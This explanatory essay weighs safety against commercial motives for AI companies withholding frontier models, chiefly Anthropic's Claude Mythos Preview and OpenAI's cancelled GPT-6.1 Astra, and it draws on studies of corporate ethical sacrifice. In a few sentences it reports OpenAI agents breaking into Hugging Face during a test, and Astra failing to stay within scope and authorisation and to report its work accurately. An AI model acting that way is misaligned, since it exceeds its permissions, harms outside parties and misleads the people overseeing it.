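# Do AI companies withhold frontier models for safety or for commercial reasons?

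## What is in dispute when an AI company holds back a model?

AI companies usually start selling a new model soon after they finish it, but occasionally a company holds one back, citing danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) called Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched a programme to repair software with the model's help, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Critics soon offered other explanations. Some said Anthropic lacked the chips to meet demand for the model, and others said the warning was a bid for publicity.

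The dispute is about why the company held the model back, which is a separate question from whether the model is dangerous. A company can hold back a dangerous model because it is short of chips, or a harmless one because it sincerely believes the model is dangerous. Much of the early comment on Mythos concerned only the danger, so it does not establish why Anthropic restricted the model. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though not all of them accepted the most alarming claims. The software developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

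The safety explanation is that the company withheld the model because it expected release to cause harm, even though withholding it came at a cost to the company. Rob Wiblin, an outsider who works at the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, holds this view. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months with weaker models. Mythos had advanced roughly twice as far as the earlier trend predicted, so Wiblin expected a general release to raise annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions, but Anthropic had decided that this was "simply not worth the risk".

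The commercial explanation is that the company withheld the model because doing so served its revenue, costs, market position, reputation or legal exposure. In *The Compute Confession*, a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) wrote that the constraint on Mythos was "not primarily about safety" and added, "It is about hardware." The subtitle called Mythos a model that Anthropic could not afford to run. The two accounts conflict over whether Anthropic had enough chips to serve the customers who would have paid for Mythos. Wiblin's estimate of hundreds of billions assumes that it did. If it did not, Anthropic could not have earned much of that money by releasing the model.

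### Forms of withholding

Withholding means not offering a finished or nearly finished model to the general public. Its opposite is general availability, which means releasing the model to any customer who accepts the terms and pays. Companies withhold models in four ways.

- Delay: the company puts off a release that it still expects to make. In February 2019 OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, kept back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It then published larger and larger versions, and the full one in November, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. Some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a stunt.
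- Limited release: the company gives access to a group of users that it chooses. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which went to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- Cancellation: the company drops the release altogether. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, after internal tests.
- Internal use only: the company's own staff work with the model and nobody outside does.

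A single model can pass through several of these. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June. A company can also cancel a model's release and still use the model internally. OpenAI cancelled Astra but hopes to build future GPT-6 models on its base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

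### Six commercial reasons

"Commercial" covers several quite different motives, and critics often slide from one to another.

The explanation critics pressed hardest in the Mythos case was a shortage of compute. The analyst Ben Thompson set out the reasoning in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A company that owns AI chips will run them at full capacity regardless, so electricity and other running costs hardly affect the decision. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost of compute, which is what the same chips would have earned in their best other use. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models. Many of its subscribers pay a flat fee, and if they had moved to a model that needed much more compute, they would have used up its chip capacity without paying more.

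Anthropic itself had written something similar in a draft blog post that it made public by accident. The draft, quoted in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, described Mythos as very expensive to serve and in need of becoming "much more efficient before any general release". This is good evidence that the company was considering cost, but it doesn't show whether cost would have been enough to stop a release.

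OpenAI took up the same theme in a note to investors, which said that "compute is now a product constraint" and estimated OpenAI's 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. The note is weak evidence about motive because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and capital. It also adds no independent evidence for the claim about Mythos, since OpenAI's support for that claim was Thompson's article, according to Ghaffary in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by pointing to an earlier statement, which was about a new supply deal and did not address Mythos.

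Another possible motive is publicity. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily, and suggests that they make their products sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* after the initial excitement. He concluded that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models and that "we were played". But Quanta's example is the system card for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI sold to anyone who would pay. If a company can publish an alarming document and still sell the model, the desire for publicity does not by itself explain why it would give up the sales.

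A third motive for holding back a model is to protect it from being copied. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a competitor catch up at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model is much harder to distil when only a few dozen known organisations can query it. Stratechery counts the resulting ability to keep prices up as a second benefit of the restriction.

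Research advantage works differently because it makes the model worth more inside the company than outside. Anthropic's employees reported being about four times as productive with Mythos as without AI, but according to Wiblin, the company estimated that this would make research as a whole much less than twice as fast. Even a modest gain compounds if rivals do not have it. Thompson adds that the leading laboratories increasingly sell products that compete with those of ordinary software firms, which gives the laboratories a reason to keep their best models off the open market.

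OpenAI faced legal and reputational risks when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general was suing the company and had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and during a test that summer, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports these events alongside the cancellation. A company facing such risks has selfish reasons to be cautious with a model that oversteps its instructions.

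The last possibility is that the model is not good enough to sell. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). These are safety faults, but paying customers would also complain about them in a programming assistant. Whatever wording the company chooses, we cannot tell from it which concern weighed more.

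These six commercial reasons do not all rest on the same assumptions. Copying and research advantage matter only if the model is exceptionally good, whereas Marcus's version of the publicity charge requires it to be less good than advertised. A sceptic can be fairly confident that at least one of the six was present, but it is much harder to show that a particular one decided whether the company held the model back.

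### Government pressure

Some decisions fit neither explanation because the company did not make them freely. In June 2026, days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic disabled both Fable and Mythos at the direction of the US government. The software developer Manton Reece doubted that this was marketing, since Anthropic was plainly annoyed. In the company's statement, which Reece (2026) quotes, Anthropic objected that the capability behind the directive was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This was the withdrawal of a model already on offer, but a government could as easily press a company before release, and less visibly. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had been discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but the disclosure does not show that officials pressed or asked it to restrict the model.

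### Weighing a general suspicion against a particular case

A simpler objection underlying the detailed ones is that companies rarely give up money on ethical grounds, so when one appears to have done so, the reason is probably commercial. This is an argument from probability, which a small example can illustrate.

Suppose a friend cancels dinner at the last minute and says they are ill. Of every 100 people who do this, suppose 20 are really ill and 80 would just rather stay at home. That 20% is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. The class, here last-minute cancellations blamed on illness, is called the reference class. If you knew nothing else, you would put the chance that your friend is ill at 20%. This is your prior, the probability you give an explanation before you consider the evidence in the particular case.

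The next day your friend does not turn up at work. Say that 16 of the 20 ill people would miss work (80%), but only 8 of the 80 others (10%). Absence is then eight times as probable if the friend was ill as if the friend was not, and this factor of eight is the likelihood ratio. Of the 24 people who miss work, 16 were ill, so the chance of illness has risen from one in five to two in three. The same sum is quicker in odds:

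posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 4) × 8 = 2 to 1

So a single piece of evidence can overcome a low prior if that evidence would be surprising under the other explanation. A heartfelt apology would not have changed the estimate if people who are ill and people who are not write equally heartfelt ones, because its likelihood ratio would be 1. A company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to release is much like the apology, because a company frightened by its model and a company hiding a shortage would both publish it.

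The choice of reference class matters just as much. If you look only at this friend's past cancellations and find that 12 out of 20 were genuine, the prior is 60%, and the same day's absence raises the probability to about 92%. People who argue about AI companies often use different reference classes without noticing. One is thinking of all large companies, another of only AI companies, and a third of the few models that anyone has held back before.

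The example is too simple in one respect. The friend was either ill or not, whereas a company can both fear what its model would do and lack the chips to serve it. Several of the people quoted above accept this. Thompson thought the danger real enough to support using Mythos to find and fix bugs, and gave the shortage of chips as one of the "other reasons" for restricting it. In a later essay, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he found Anthropic's conduct quite understandable and thought the company was unusual in how it justified itself. An analysis in Mint took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the programme, but noted that Anthropic would eventually charge participants five times the price of its previous model. Proof of a commercial benefit therefore does not refute the safety explanation, though it remains to be asked whether the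 company would have held the model back without that benefit.

The answer affects how far outsiders can rely on voluntary restraint, and in April 2026 they had little else to rely on. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described the industry as "barely regulated at all". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on safeguards for increasingly capable models, did not require the restriction either, as the company said in a footnote to the System Card. If Anthropic restricted the model because it feared harm, there is some reason to expect it to make the same choice when doing so is expensive. If it did so because it was short of chips, the restraint should weaken as capacity grows, and Anthropic had already arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027.

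## How often do companies accept large losses for ethical reasons?

The sceptic's argument starts from the claim that companies rarely give up money for ethical reasons. Nobody keeps a record of such decisions, so any estimate of how often they happen has to come from studies of ordinary companies that faced a moral choice. A few of these studies are good enough to give a rough figure.

*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) starts from the usual definition of corporate responsibility as sacrificing profits in the social interest. The sacrifice must be voluntary and go beyond what the law and the company's contracts require. A car maker that recalls a model on a regulator's orders loses money, but that loss is not a sacrifice in this sense.

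Bénabou and Tirole separate three views of why companies act responsibly. The first is that they are thinking long-term. A company pays for pollution control now to avoid paying for lawsuits, boycotts and cleanup later, or it takes a responsible stance to keep regulators away. The second is delegated philanthropy, in which customers, investors or staff want some good done and bear the cost themselves, as when people choose a coffee chain because it buys fair-trade beans. The third is insider-initiated philanthropy, in which managers or directors spend the company's money on causes they personally care about.

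Only insider-initiated philanthropy typically lowers profit. A patient company expects to profit in the long run, and in delegated philanthropy the customers make the sacrifice. The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a company that ties managers' bonuses to environmental results. The company may want to do good, or it may expect a carbon tax and want its equipment ready. They suggest that a company that advertises such a policy heavily to its shareholders is probably meeting a demand, while one that keeps it confidential is more likely acting on conviction.

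Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, asked whether companies may sacrifice profits in the social interest, whether they can, whether they do and whether they should. American law does little to prevent such sacrifices, because courts seldom second-guess a business decision that managers can connect to the company's interests. Competition is a stronger obstacle, because a company that bears costs its rivals avoid will lose customers or investors unless something protects it from competition. They found little solid evidence that companies actually make such sacrifices, since a company that does more than the law requires may expect to profit from it.

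Studies that compare responsible companies' profits with those of other companies do not show how often companies accept large losses for ethical reasons. Bénabou and Tirole report that the correlation between responsibility and profit is either absent or slightly positive. This does not establish that good conduct costs nothing, because patience and delegated philanthropy should raise the correlation, insider philanthropy should lower it, and any large sample contains all three. Profitable companies can also best afford good works, so their profits may be the cause of their good conduct. A minority of companies could be making real sacrifices that do not show up in the average.

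### What directors bargain for when they sell a company

A more direct test is whether company leaders help other people at shareholders' expense when the law permits it. More than thirty American states gave them this permission, mostly in the 1980s, by passing constituency statutes. These laws allow directors selling a company to consider its employees, customers, suppliers and home town as well as its shareholders.

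*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines sales of such companies to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs afterwards. Research cited in the article found that employment at public companies fell by 13%, relative to similar companies, in the two years after a private equity buyout.

The three legal scholars looked for every such deal worth at least $50 million between 2000 and 2019 and found 110, involving companies incorporated in 17 states. For each deal, they read the acquisition agreement and the proxy statement, which explains the deal to shareholders before they vote. They recorded how the two sides negotiated, what the sellers obtained, and for whom.

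The sellers did bargain. Half of the negotiations lasted more than about six months, and in 78% of the deals the buyer ended up improving its price. Shareholders received on average 30% more than the earlier share price. The selling company's executives together received an average of $24 million in payments connected with their jobs, besides what they earned on their own shares. The sellers obtained much less for anyone else:

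| What the sellers negotiated | Share of the 110 deals |
|---|---|
| Limits on firing employees | 3% |
| Protection for customers | 1% |
| Protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | 0% |
| A pledge to keep the headquarters where it was | 8% |
| A pledge to continue local investment or philanthropy | 4% |

Even these figures overstate the protections that sellers obtained. Every agreement that limited firing also denied employees the right to enforce the limit, and the pledges about headquarters did not specify which staff or operations had to stay. In 68% of the deals, the buyer promised to maintain the pay of the employees it kept, usually for about a year, but it remained free to dismiss them.

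Bebchuk and colleagues considered four explanations other than self-interest. Directors might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, or feared that courts would follow a Delaware rule favouring the best price for shareholders. They might also have worried that shareholders would vote the deal down, or have absorbed the norm that shareholders come first. Bebchuk and colleagues judged all four unlikely to account for the pattern and attributed it to incentives, because leaders' own wealth rises with the share price and they have no comparable stake in what happens to employees after the sale.

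This is the best evidence for the sceptic because it counts every completed sale of a certain kind, including those nobody boasted about. It probably understates somewhat how often companies make large sacrifices for ethical reasons. A board that refused to sell to private equity for the sake of its staff would have given up the most money, but its company would not appear in a list of completed sales. Leaders who are selling their company also have less reputation to protect than leaders who will deal with the same customers and employees next year.

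### Leaving Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, thousands of foreign companies faced the same moral question of whether to keep doing business in Russia. Sanctions still allowed most Western companies to stay, so leaving was a choice for many of them.

Estimates of how many Western companies left Russia differ widely. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, looked for confirmed sales or closures of Russian subsidiaries and found that 8.5% of companies from the European Union and the G7 had divested at least one by the end of November 2022. The study covered 1,404 companies, according to the University of St. Gallen (2023), where Evenett taught. Meanwhile, a team at Yale reported an "exodus" of more than 1,000 companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind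 exodus of Western companies* describes the dispute. The figures differ partly because Yale counted companies that had curtailed their operations, which a company can do without selling anything.

The share has grown slowly since. In July 2026 the Kyiv School of Economics counted 565 international companies that had left completely, 13.1% of those in its database. Another 31.9% had suspended operations or announced that they would leave, and 55% were still there.

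Foreign companies' withdrawal from Russia would be strong evidence against the sceptic's base rate if all of the exits were ethical sacrifices. The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war* reports an audit by the consultancy Kept of some 300 companies from countries that Moscow considers hostile. All had significant assets in Russia and yearly revenue there of at least a billion rubles, about $12 million. By the end of 2024, 62% had withdrawn fully.

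Most companies that left Russia probably did not do so mainly for ethical reasons. If they had, the companies with the most to lose should have left nearly as readily as the rest. But Balyuk and Fedyk (2023), in *Divesting under Pressure*, found that American companies with a greater share of their operations in Russia were more likely to stay. Pajuste and Toniolo (2022), in *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine*, examined the large American and European companies in two share indices and found that those that quickly announced a withdrawal had little revenue in Russia.

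Public pressure may also have mattered. Pajuste and Toniolo collected tweets calling for boycotts during the first 60 days of the war and found that companies facing more viral campaigns were more likely to leave. This is a correlation, and campaigners may have targeted companies that were already considering leaving. The campaigns focused on the best-known companies and largely spared mid-sized ones, which on average depended most on Russia. That may partly explain why a count of large Western companies gives a much higher rate than a count of all companies.

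The companies' stated reasons don't help much in judging their motives. Pajuste and Toniolo note that managers cited the interests of employees, customers and society both for leaving Russia and for staying, and that some who stayed described goods as essential when they plainly were not. Companies also did not always leave after announcing that they would. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Navigating market exits* examines Swedish businesses that had announced their withdrawal but that investigators still found in Russia.

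The exit rate is only a loose guide to how many companies took a loss for moral reasons. Some companies would have left but could not find a buyer on terms the Russian government would accept. Others left because sanctions had made business difficult or because they feared that Moscow would seize their assets, and some foreign owners sell in any year. The link between exposure and exit is more informative, since it suggests that companies were less willing to leave when leaving would cost them more.

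### Four well-known cases

People who think better of companies usually answer with examples, and four American ones come up often.

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, first withdrew only the affected batches, then extended the recall nationwide some days later, after a copycat poisoning in California. The recall covered about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. The company's chairman, James Burke, credited its credo, a 1943 statement that puts the people who use its products ahead of its shareholders. The poisoner had tampered with bottles that were already in shops, so the company was not at fault and could have defended a smaller recall.

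By then the commercial case for a full recall was strong. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from more than a third to less than a tenth within weeks, so Johnson & Johnson lost little money by destroying bottles it was unlikely to sell. The company brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging and recovered most of the lost share in about a year.

Merck gave up far more when it withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis drug, in September 2004. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion the year before, about a ninth of the company's revenue. A trial had just shown that taking it for more than 18 months roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack or stroke compared with a placebo. Merck said it could probably have kept selling the drug with a new warning, but that withdrawing it was the responsible course. It acted within about a week of learning the result, and its shares fell by more than a quarter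 in a day.

However, a trial published in 2000 had already shown more heart attacks among Vioxx patients than among patients on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug must be protecting the heart, and kept selling Vioxx. By 2004, continued sales would also have exposed the company to more potential lawsuits. It later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, and in 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to resolve government charges over its marketing of the drug. Even if the withdrawal was an ethical decision, Merck had reason to doubt the drug's safety for four years before making it.

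In February 2014 the pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco, which it estimated would cost it $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said that cigarettes had no place in a company that provides health care. The decision also fit the company's business strategy. CVS earned most of its money from prescriptions and from managing drug benefits for employers and insurers, and it wanted hospitals as partners for its in-store clinics. It renamed itself CVS Health when it stopped selling tobacco. Total revenue rose by about a tenth that year because of the pharmacy business, while sales of general goods in its existing shops fell. Its main rival, Walgreens, faced the same choice and kept selling tobacco, so the commercial case was not obvious to everyone in the industry, though it may have been stronger for CVS.

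The last case is Dick's Sporting Goods, which stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines in February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. It also stopped selling any gun to customers under 21. The gunman had legally bought a shotgun from Dick's, though he did not use it in the attack. Ed Stack, the chief executive, later estimated that the decision cost about $250 million in sales, or 3% of a year's revenue. The company also destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles that it could have returned to the manufacturers. Hunting was a weak part of the business, and Dick's later removed the hunting department from hundreds of stores and used the space for goods that sold better. But the company knew the decision would anger many of its customers, and it is hard to see a commercial reason for destroying the rifles.

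Stack could also risk offending shareholders because he controlled a majority of the votes. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's point that when investors only want the highest return, managers need some protection from them to practise philanthropy on a significant scale. Whether managers at AI companies have similar protection depends on how those companies are governed.

I would not dismiss any of the four as pure calculation.

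The Dick's case comes closest to a deliberate sacrifice, and only Merck's loss was large relative to the company's revenue. But these cases are famous because they are unusual, so they show that companies sometimes accept losses for ethical reasons, not how often they do.

### Why the rate is hard to measure

Estimates of what a decision cost usually come from the company that made it. CVS and Dick's both reported lost sales, which are larger than lost profit because a shop that stops selling cigarettes, for example, also stops buying them. CVS put the effect on its earnings at about 17 cents a share. With roughly 1.2 billion shares, that is about $200 million a year, a tenth of its lost-sales figure. A company has a reason to quote the larger number if it wants credit for its restraint, or the smaller one if it is facing angry shareholders.

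If managers drop a harmful product at the planning stage, nobody estimates the profit it would have made or issues a press release, so the refusal leaves no record. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, and it makes companies look worse than they are. Publicity also distorts the evidence because, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, people discount advertised good deeds. The decisions outsiders can count are therefore mostly publicized ones, whose motives they have the most reason to doubt.

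Hindsight can also distort judgments about motive. Business schools now teach the Tylenol recall as a model of crisis management, but Johnson & Johnson did not know in October 1982 that the brand would recover. If the brand had failed, the same recall would look like a costly act of conscience. Motive depends on what the company expected when it decided, and a later profit is weak evidence of that. A commercial decision can also look ethical, as when a company leaves a failing business and cites a principle as the reason.

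Finally, the rate depends on what counts as an occasion to accept a loss. If every day that a shop sells cigarettes counts as a chance to stop, the rate is practically zero for any company. It is more sensible to count only distinct decisions in which the profitable course was legal, the leaders knew it would probably harm others, and the alternative would cost enough for shareholders to notice.

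### A rough range

Counted that way, companies accept the loss between a few percent and 10% of the time. The company sales suggest the lower end. Only 3% of the deals limited the buyer's freedom to fire employees, and Bebchuk and colleagues judged that the much more common promise to maintain pay had little practical significance. The broad counts of departures from Russia, at 8.5% and later 13.1%, are a little higher, but they include companies that left for commercial reasons or had little to lose. The range would be lower without some allowance for refusals that nobody saw. It is a judgement, and someone who treats most of the large companies' exits from Russia as ethical would put it well above 10%.

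The low rate is also a share of all the occasions on which a company could have made such a sacrifice, whereas the dispute about AI models concerns companies that have already withheld something and given an ethical reason. Suppose that 1,000 companies face a costly moral choice, and 50 of them accept the loss on principle and say so. Suppose that another 50 take the same step because it suits their business, but also cite their principles. Half of the 100 announcements are then sincere, even though only 5% of the companies made a sacrifice. If 450 companies had cited principles for a business decision instead of 50, only 10% of the announcements would be sincere. None of these studies measured how many companies do this, so the low rate alone cannot show how likely an announcement is to be sincere.

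## Do AI companies behave differently from other companies?

The estimate of a few percent to 10% comes from companies that sold themselves to private equity and from Western businesses in Russia. People who trust AI companies more than that think the comparison is unfair. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. They have let outsiders with no stake in the profits choose most of the directors, and some of the company's employees think the technology could kill everyone. If these differences change how Anthropic behaves, the rate for ordinary companies is a poor guide to what it will do.

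### The reference class problem

Most events fit several classes, and their probability changes with the class we put them in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They had usually treated it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it also affects the other main definitions, including probability as a person's degree of belief. A sceptic therefore can't avoid the problem by calling 5% a personal hunch, since the hunch also rests on some comparison.

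Hájek argues that every probability is conditional on something. We can't say how likely Anthropic is to give up profit for safety until we specify what kind of company we take it to be. On this view, there is no single correct reference class, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to rely on.

As a venture-funded company, Anthropic probably does no better than the general range, and it may do worse because a young company that turns down revenue may not survive. Its status as a public benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose in its charter, should raise the rate, though none of the studies in the previous section measured such companies separately. Anthropic was also founded by people who feared the product they were about to build. Hardly any other companies fit that description besides OpenAI in its early years, DeepMind (which Google bought in 2014) and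 a few smaller laboratories.

Even good figures for venture-funded companies and for public benefit corporations would not show how companies that are both behave. Suppose that 10 of 100 venture-funded companies accept the loss when they face a costly moral choice, that 8 of 20 public benefit corporations do, and that five companies belong to both groups. The rates for the two groups are 10% and 40%, but all five of the shared companies could have accepted the loss, or none of them, so their rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

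The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed judging a case by the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The narrowest class for an AI company is AI companies, but there are too few of them to provide reliable statistics. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. The remaining evidence is whether anything about AI companies should make them act differently from other companies, and how they have acted so far.

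### Who controls the companies

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

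This is a weak constraint by itself. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, so the public has no way to enforce it. The directors who sold their companies under constituency statutes were also free to protect employees, but they hardly ever did. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so the legal form can't explain any difference between the two companies.

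Anthropic's more unusual feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company's success so that they can weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors who have that power.

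The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus on the blog thezvi, doubts that the Trust would be decisive in a conflict. By his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and its chair comes from global health. As far as is publicly known, the Trust has never stopped a release.

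The seven founders have more immediate power. A company they own jointly holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so outside investors can't outvote them. This gives the founders the protection from investors that Bénabou and Tirole say managers need. They could give up a great deal of profit without losing their positions, as Ed Stack could at Dick's Sporting Goods.

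But founders can use that freedom for any purpose. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders also kept voting control and told investors that "Google is not a conventional company". Seven years later, the Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceiving users about their privacy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) compares Anthropic with Google but doesn't predict that Anthropic will go the same way. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, which spent years resisting outside shareholders who wanted more caution about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

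Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity. Bebchuk and colleagues blamed directors' neglect of employees on incentives, since leaders gain when the share price rises. The pledge weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. A founder who honours the pledge will keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar of share value, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, and a fifth of that is still a fortune. A founder who hopes to fund a large charitable programme also wants the shares to be worth more.

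AI companies also face pressure from their employees. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years above 10% (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Researchers who hold such views may leave if their company ignores them, and they are hard to replace. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and soon moved to Anthropic.

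In the best test so far of what employees will do, OpenAI's staff sided with investors against the board. In November 2023 the board, whose members had no duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. The board had not accused Altman of releasing an unsafe model, so this was not a direct choice between safety and money. But it showed that a board with the legal power to ignore investors may be unable to use that power.

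Fear of AI doesn't always lead companies to hold back. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's belief that it has to build advanced models itself to lead on safety. A company that believes this has a moral reason to stay at the frontier, and it needs revenue to stay there.

### Capital, competition and the prospectus

Anthropic depends less on new investors than it used to. It raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google, which sell competing AI models. By 30 June 2026 it had raised a total of $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments. An investor who threatened not to invest again would have little influence over it.

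Anthropic's bills are a bigger source of pressure. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the company's commitments for computing capacity at more than $475 billion over the next seven to ten years. Anthropic can't cancel most of them, so it owes the money whether or not it has a new model to sell. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use and can cut their spending at any time.

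Anthropic discussed these pressures in the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a press release but also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's warning that it may put safety ahead of profit does not commit the company to anything, and it helps protect the company from shareholders who later complain.

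In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned investors of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In its public filing, Anthropic describes a "different approach from that of a typical company" and adds that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

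Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might get them wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It was more definite about why it has to keep releasing models, calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" in the September draft, as Wang and Soni report. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. It also reports Anthropic's warning that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster.

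Anthropic's reported actions are more informative than these warnings, though most of them could have either safety or commercial motives. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A stolen model could do harm, but it would also help Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators, which it called "commercially attractive". It said its chips were better used for "research and safety priorities", though research is also how it develops its next product.

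Anthropic's disclosure about customers who broke its rules counts against it. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion out of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. Many of the violations may have been harmless, and cutting off every suspect at once would punish innocent customers. But stricter enforcement would also cost Anthropic money, as it told investors.

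On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that the appeal concerned future models able to automate AI research entirely, and that Opus 5.5 was not one of them. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company.

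A company has reason to stress the commercial benefits of frequent releases when it speaks to investors and its conscience when it speaks to the public, so neither audience gets a neutral account. But the commercial argument rests on revenue figures that anyone can check, while companies have so far mostly just said that they are willing to forgo a release.

### Early caution, 2019 to 2022

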